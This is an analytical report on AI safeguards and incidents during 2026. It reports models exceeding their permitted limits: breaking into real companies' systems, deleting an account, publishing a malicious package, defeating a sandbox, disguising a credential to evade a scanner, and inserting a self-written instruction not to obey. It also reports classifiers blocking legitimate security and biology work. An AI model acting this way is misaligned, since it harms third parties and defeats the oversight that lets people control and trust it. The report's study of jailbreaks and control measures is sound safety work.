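The most serious jailbreaks give somewhat better evidence of progress. Four techniques got the oldest system to answer all eight questions in at least half the normal detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. One technique did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme managed it against the last two systems, although testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using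 automated tools and substantial effort. The newest system's clean result therefore doesn't prove that such experts would fail against it.

Disguising a request to get it past a classifier can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a difficult science test on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore get much worse answers than an honest user, though a better disguise might lower performance less.

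Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system refused 0.05% of requests during a month running alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. This comparison overstates the gain from the new methods, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own tests, and both intermediate versions refused less than the newest. Still, 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of those requests deserve refusal.

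The first version added about 23% to the cost of running the model. If the older design in the table had a similar overhead, the newest system would add less than 1%. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, and that this cut into the company's profit margins (Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026)). A company under commercial pressure can keep a safeguard much more easily if it adds a few per cent to costs rather than a quarter.

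### Legitimate work that the classifiers block

Weapons classifiers have a refusal rate of one in 2,000 on ordinary traffic. In computer security, dangerous requests are much more like useful ones, and Anthropic sorts them into four groups for Fable 5.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws other models can't | Block for now |
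| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

"Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence. The hospital's tester and the criminal would both be in the second row. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work there differ in who is doing it and with whose permission. A request is not proof of either, since a criminal can claim to have permission. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

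Because classifiers miss some dangerous requests, Anthropic sets them to also block some that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made Fable's larger than in any earlier launch. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, and the user gets a notice. This is less annoying than a refusal, but someone who paid for the better model gets an answer from the weaker one.

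Anthropic widened the safety margin again after Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards in June. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also raises more false alarms for programmers doing routine coding and debugging (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the jailbreak as a plain failure because guardrails meant to stop cyberattacks had lasted only days. Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak that reached into the safety margin but not the dangerous abilities behind it. Anthropic says every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and found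 them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the classifier let through material it was supposed to block, and that material was probably of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for such cases, from 0 for findings of no practical importance to 4 for critical ones. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that other tools don't, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to find. One that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. Amazon's finding would presumably score 0 or close to it. Anthropic proposed the scale after the government had shut down its model over that finding, so it had an obvious interest in the result. Scoring such jailbreaks 0 is still sensible, because an attacker gains nothing from breaking into Fable to get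 what Haiku already provides.

The biology classifier blocked far more legitimate work at first. It switched people asking about lab results or studying for an exam to the weaker model, just as it did anyone planning a weapon. The retrained version reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable still isn't usable for professional biology or drug development. Legitimate work in these fields overlaps with dangerous work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

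### Trusted Access for Cyber

If a classifier can't tell a hired security tester from a criminal, the provider can check users' identities. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a larger one called Daybreak.

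Individuals and organisations apply separately, and individuals must be at least 18. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and its security skills, the defensive work they want to do, the workspace they will use and their identity. Approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI also considers the risks of the proposed use and whether the applicant can strengthen the security of others. The last consideration favours maintainers of widely used software over someone who only wants to protect a small business.

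In April, the higher tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse security work less often. TestingCatalog reports that it could help analysts inspect a compiled program for malware without the source code. At the time, OpenAI was opening the access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Even after releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, OpenAI kept the model's most sensitive security and biology functions for trusted defenders.

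If the checks that NeuralTrust describes on every conversation also apply to approved users, monitoring continues after approval. OpenAI would presumably set different limits for these users. It can also act against an account whose owner breaks the rules, which matters more for approved users because the model refuses fewer of their requests.

Anthropic uses the same approach in biology, where its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with looser safeguards. Both companies are basing part of the decision about what to allow on who sends a request instead of what it says. This helps legitimate experts a lot, but it does little to protect against careless ones, and approval removes some of the refusals that might have made them reconsider.

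It also reduces privacy. A security researcher may have promised a client not to reveal which systems they are testing, and describing their work could reveal them. Someone investigating a government's use of spyware may not want their name in a company's records. Such people can keep using the ordinary model and accept its refusals. Monitoring affects ordinary users too, because a classifier has to process every conversation to find the few dangerous ones. An automatic check is less intrusive than a person reading the conversation, but the provider can use flagged conversations to review accounts only if it keeps some record of them.

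### Operators and customers who fine-tune

Most people reach a model through an operator's product, so the provider may know the operator but not the person typing. Operators agree to usage policies when they open an account, and these bind them whatever their system prompt says. The provider then has grounds to suspend an operator who breaks the policies, but a careless operator can mean to follow them and still leave out a safety instruction.

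A hosted classifier is more useful here because, unlike Mistral's guardrails, it runs even if the operator forgets to add safeguards. But it covers only the subjects in its constitution. A classifier trained on weapons and malware won't help an operator who runs a chatbot for teenagers and forgets to include instructions about eating disorders.

Permissions can also be too broad within an organisation. OpenAI requires an administrator to switch on Daybreak access for a particular user or project. A careful company would enable it for its security team but not for its customer service chatbot. If both shared a project, customers might reach functions that OpenAI meant only for vetted defenders.

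Fine-tuning changes the model that the safeguards were designed for. A separate classifier works on the model's input and output text, so it can still catch some of what a weakened model no longer refuses. But a probe depends on the model's internal activations, which fine-tuning changes. Cunningham and colleagues built their probe for the finished Claude model it guards. A provider that used such a probe on customers' fine-tuned versions would have to check that it still worked on each one.

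Before hosting a fine-tuned model, the provider can also require a safety audit like the one Qi and colleagues recommend, so that the model is checked even if the customer never thought about safety.

### How much effort an attack takes

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own testers and decide which results to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

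The effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards had risen sharply in some cases. For requests about biological misuse, AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long with one leading model as with another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours. That would discourage most people who were merely curious or annoyed by a refusal, but a skilled attacker with a serious purpose could still do it in a working day.

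A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, attributed the improvement to companies' targeted spending on separate classifiers and on training against attacks, not to smarter models. The report likewise found that large differences in robustness usually reflected how much effort and money a company had put into its defences (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). A more capable model therefore won't necessarily be better protected than the last one, and a company that cuts its safety budget could end up with weaker defences.

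Protection also varies within one model, which may be well protected against questions about pathogens but poorly protected against questions about fraud. The talk's figure of about five hours is for biological misuse on one system, and companies have invested heavily in that narrow area. According to the talk, results differ between subjects, providers and kinds of access.

AISI later tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported.

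OpenAI said it had used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce and fix any jailbreak that people reported. The hours measure how much effort went into the search, but even a search this large can miss something an inventive person would try.

The hours in these tests measure the time to the first success. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text or a recipe for writing one, so other people can copy it with almost no effort, just as they can copy a careless prompt. Anthropic's severity scale therefore gives its highest discoverability score to techniques that are already public. One advantage of a hosted model is that the provider can protect every customer at once by retraining its classifier. Amazon's technique worked against Fable in June but was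 mostly ineffective by July.

AISI's figures may also understate what a real attacker has to do. Official testers have the provider's permission to fail thousands of times, but a criminal who sends the same failed requests gives the provider thousands of chances to notice and suspend the account. How much harder this makes the attack depends on how well the provider reviews requests and how easily the criminal can get another account, and AISI's hours don't measure either.

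### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Some people can avoid having to get past classifiers by gaining access that was never meant for them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group communicating through a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The group gained access through the systems of a company that worked for Anthropic.

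One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group also had information about the company's usual practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and used it to guess where the model was. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access, but hadn't carried out cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

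The damage may have been small because the group apparently meant no harm, but the restriction failed on the first day. A hostile group with the same contractor could have used the model for about two weeks before the press reported it. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its own monitoring had not found the intruders first.

Better classifiers might not have helped much. Glasswing's partners needed the model to find and test software flaws, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker would also have blocked their work. A model with loose content filters depends heavily on its account checks, and those checks are only as good as the least careful company with access. Each organisation that Anthropic added in June brought its own staff and suppliers, so the number of people who could carelessly expose access grew much faster than the number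 of approved organisations.

### A standard that rises with the model

In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. This is at first hard to reconcile with the tests, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system guarding against weapons misuse.

But the required standard depends on the model as well as the classifier. If attackers make n attempts, a share f of them succeeds and each success does damage d, the expected damage is

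n · f · d

A model that can do ten times as much damage needs a classifier that fails a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. The published tests also mainly used weapons questions on earlier Claude models, so they don't show how well a classifier would recognise a dangerous step in a long hacking task by a stronger model.

The statement is evidence against Anthropic's own product, which makes it more believable than the company's praise for its safeguards. It also means the company was willing to delay sales of at least some models when its classifiers fell short. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so the products Anthropic was already selling arrived on time. The post's main complaint, that only Anthropic can verify its delay in training and decide when it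 is satisfied, also applies to the classifiers. Unless the company publishes its standard, outsiders can't tell whether a later release met it or Anthropic lowered it.

Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside checking. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. The company is also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring (Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). If the evaluators can test the classifiers before the next release and publish their findings, customers will have better evidence than the company's word.

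## Laboratories' own reports on internal use

The classifiers and account checks that companies apply to their customers often don't apply inside the companies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. Anthropic had given its models false information about their surroundings. In a separate case, an OpenAI model violated a written limit on where it could publish its work.

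### Why internal use needs its own rules

Employees usually get a model before anyone else, and some models are never released. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described a model called Model 2, which performed noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release Model 2.

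Safeguards are often weaker for internal use, sometimes for a good reason. A tester who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has to switch off the classifiers that would block the attempt. Other gaps are harder to justify. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers didn't run on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with Claude (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on the August report, lists another lapse, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

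Staff also write the task instructions. A researcher who sets up a test may decide what the model reads, which tools it gets and which safeguards stay on. Automated systems may then run the same instructions, including any mistakes, thousands of times. Hubinger and colleagues called for internal coordination with this kind of danger in mind, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now lists dangerous use "within Anthropic itself" among the things to prevent.

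### What Anthropic told its models

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident. In August, it found a fourth case that the review had missed. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as capture the flag.

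Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they had no internet access. The machines in the exercise had a live connection, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the hidden text, so the models had no instruction to stay off the internet.

| Model | Problem with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
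|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Broke into the company's systems and, in one run, deleted a user account | In that run, it lost access |
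| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that nobody had published | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the incidents on how the exercises were set up. A model that believes it has no internet access has some reason to treat every system it reaches as part of the exercise, and realistic details are weak evidence that a system is real, because such exercises often include them. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

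In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic revised its view and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

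The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's output described its target as possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without this evidence. It abandoned its original route only when the text included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

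Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. In replays, it used the company's site 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read the site. A firm note in the user's message reduced the rate to zero.

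The false statement therefore probably contributed to the incidents, but correcting it wouldn't have been enough for either model. Opus 4.7 needed to be told what it was allowed to do. AISI reported another case in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)), so a mistaken claim about the connection can't explain that case.

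The September assessment also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal one, stopped when it realised that its target was real. When researchers replayed that moment for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

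1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

The decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued much longer. Anthropic doesn't know which is right.

Giving the internal model a way to quit helped more. In another replay, the instructions said that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, so a working command for quitting might well have prevented that incident.

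### How quickly a reminder lost its effect

Anthropic also tested whether a written limit could stop Mythos 5 once an attack was under way. Researchers inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, then varied how many turns the model took between reading it and reaching the harmful action.

| Turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
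| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns, although it was still in the text. The effect faded much faster than in the ordinary long conversations Gamage measured, perhaps because Mythos 5 had already spent many turns pursuing its plan. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. A researcher who types a correction and goes back to other work may therefore have changed the model's behavior very little.

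Newer models seem better, though not safe. In a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models also caused harm only after correctly concluding that the exercise was a simulation.

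Part of the weakness of Mythos 5 comes from a choice Anthropic made during training. The company trained one version partly on tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls this choice a mistake.

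### A model that posted to GitHub

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a clearer conflict between instructions. OpenAI staff had limited access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. During a test on NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, they told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for results to be submitted on GitHub, and opened a public submission there.

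OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks a user's instruction above text that a model finds while working, so the model should have followed the user's limit. It may have failed to do so because it ranked the two texts wrongly, or because it no longer retained the limit well enough. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions better kept them aligned for longer.

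The sandbox, an isolated computing environment, should have blocked the submission regardless of which text the model followed. Earlier models had given up at this point, but the new one kept trying for about an hour until it found a weakness. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later records cite it. The training trick was harmless, but the same sequence of actions could have made a customer's data public.

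In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked a credential it was trying to use, it disguised the credential and openly stated that it did so to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt the session and alert the user.

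OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have signalled every program the model could control on its machine to shut down at once. Its low severity was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before running.

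OpenAI restored limited access and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since. On the day it published this, the company concluded that its models had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because it happened during security tests, which the new safeguards for staff use didn't cover.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

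Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them solve their tests. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that its products use, according to its August technical report. The main remaining barrier was the sandbox, which the agents got past.

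The trouble had begun in May with tasks that agents could not complete. OpenAI asked one agent to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents but unintentionally gave it no way to open the links. The agent searched for a way out instead of reporting the problem. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a request for it on a shared internal service, and other agents soon began leaving notes there too.

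Staff had several chances to stop this:

- By 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using the notes and had seen agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They took it offline and added restrictions, but security tests resumed two days later.
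- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the importance of the agents' notes in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended harm. The people who let the test continue were careless users in a fairly ordinary way, because they treated a broken safety condition as a technical nuisance.

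OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were at odds with their assigned tasks. Whether a written limit would have stopped them depends partly on their training. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack and told models that exploiting an unrelated flaw wouldn't count as solving the task. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating, and that version attacked it in 38% of runs.

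Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped internal testing environments over the summer, and that some of the industry's escaped models hacked into real systems.

### Instructions that a model wrote for itself

In all these cases, people wrote the original instructions. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, OpenAI reported in September that an unreleased model in its Astra family had inserted its own instructions while preparing an answer, though neither the developer nor the user had asked for them. One read "You don't obey corporations or governments" and added that the model had no duty to comply with the user.

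A language model's output can become part of its input. If C is the text people supplied and w is an instruction that the model adds, whatever comes next follows

P(X | C, w)

instead of P(X | C). The model has then written part of the conditional it continues from. An operator may have reviewed every word of C without ever seeing w. Training a model to give its own text less authority than a system message should help, but the text can still influence what it writes next, as the effect of earlier answers in *OffTopicEval* suggests.

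OpenAI said that the insertions were rare and easy to detect, that they didn't affect the model's answers, and that it had fixed the errors. If that is right, the practical danger was small. But this is the company's own judgement, and Fakti gives no figures for how often the insertions happened and doesn't explain how OpenAI established that they had no effect. Such insertions would matter more in an agent that works for days and saves notes for later. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had already written notes that changed what other agents did.

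### Rules that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its records, and also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When outside tests resumed, it asked every partner that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- Tests run in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each one. Tests that need the internet require a separate arrangement.
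- Before the real test, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Partners confirm that each task is solvable in principle, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look elsewhere.
- Prompts state which targets and actions are in scope, and give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
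- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model goes out of bounds.

The change of wording is easy to make and fixes a defect, because "You do not have internet access" is no use once it turns out to be false. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone has left the connection open. But the reminder experiment suggests that a sentence at the start of a 30-hour run won't be enough by itself. Removing the connection is a stronger safeguard, although OpenAI's agents found a way onto the open internet without a permitted route.

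Monitoring has to cover both failures. Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in its incidents, which is to be expected because the classifier was built in response to them. A separate new monitor, which reads records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

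The company has also extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls directly address carelessness, since employees can't forget a safeguard that the company's software adds automatically.

Internal access has become slower too. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one advanced model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson reports that the company will also try waiting two weeks before it uses new frontier models to help train later ones. Without the wait, a flaw in a model that produces training data or judges answers could pass into its successor before anyone noticed.

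A two-week delay is short compared with how long some of these problems went unnoticed. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The delay will help only if people use it to search the model's records and test the model on long tasks, and if they are willing to extend the delay when they find a problem.

OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes tighter limits on network access across its research systems, regular automated security tests, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. The central process might have helped in June, when on-call staff saw one alert but apparently missed the pattern that had been building since May.

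### Who checks the companies' accounts

Nearly all the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also chose which records to publish. It relied heavily on language models to grade its experiments and admits that it couldn't check every grade by hand.

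A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar objects that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then went undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter also says there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, and the January case strengthens it. But Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and reported finding nothing else as serious.

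Companies can also limit an outside review by choosing its dates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis covers the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but the missed warnings of May and June fall outside that week, so the public account of those warnings depends on OpenAI.

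Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could go further, because they may see a problem before the company has decided whether to disclose it, but they still need the company's permission to work there.

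### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using these models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

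The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Without deaths or injuries, an incident like those of 2026 would probably qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably argue that many of the early warnings at OpenAI didn't meet this test.

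New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect the model against insiders and outside attackers. They must give regulators a full report on a model by the time they put it on the European market. They may therefore never have to submit one for a model they don't plan to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

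None of these rules specifies who inside a company may use a model, or how long it must be tested first. SB 53 mainly requires developers to write down their own practices and follow them. Regulators can enforce those commitments, but a company that commits to less has less to comply with.

### The staff dispute

Employees have also disagreed about who should have access. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

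One proposal is for companies to keep future frontier models in-house and sell only more limited products based on them. This would keep the models away from careless and malicious customers and make it harder for outsiders to find ways past the safeguards. But it would also leave the strongest models with the people and automated systems that often use them with the fewest protections.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first.

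The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are among thousands of staff. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to argue against keeping models internal, because it sells access to them. But the year's incidents support its argument. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

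## Measurements of how soon other organisations have the same capability

A company that withholds a model, or guards it with classifiers and identity checks, protects people only from that model. Much of the protection ends once someone else offers the same capability without the precautions. Hubinger and colleagues expected rivals to copy powerful models sooner than they adopted the care needed to use them. Open-weight models are the clearest example of capability without precautions, because anyone can run them without a provider watching. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones.

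### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They counted the time from that date to the day being measured as the lag.

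The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results. Epoch used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April. It scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Whether it had caught up with Gemini depends on the margin of error allowed.

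AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only computer security. It compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier, and puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

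The upper end comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it can't carry out a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

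The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, including one for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
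|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

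### Why a lag in one ability may not hold for another

GLM-5.2 was almost level with the best closed models in some subjects and far behind in others. In CAISI's tests, it answered 91% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 93% for Claude Mythos Preview. But most leading models now do well on those questions, so the test barely distinguishes between them. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another programming language, while Mythos Preview scored 80%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on building attacks from known browser flaws, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

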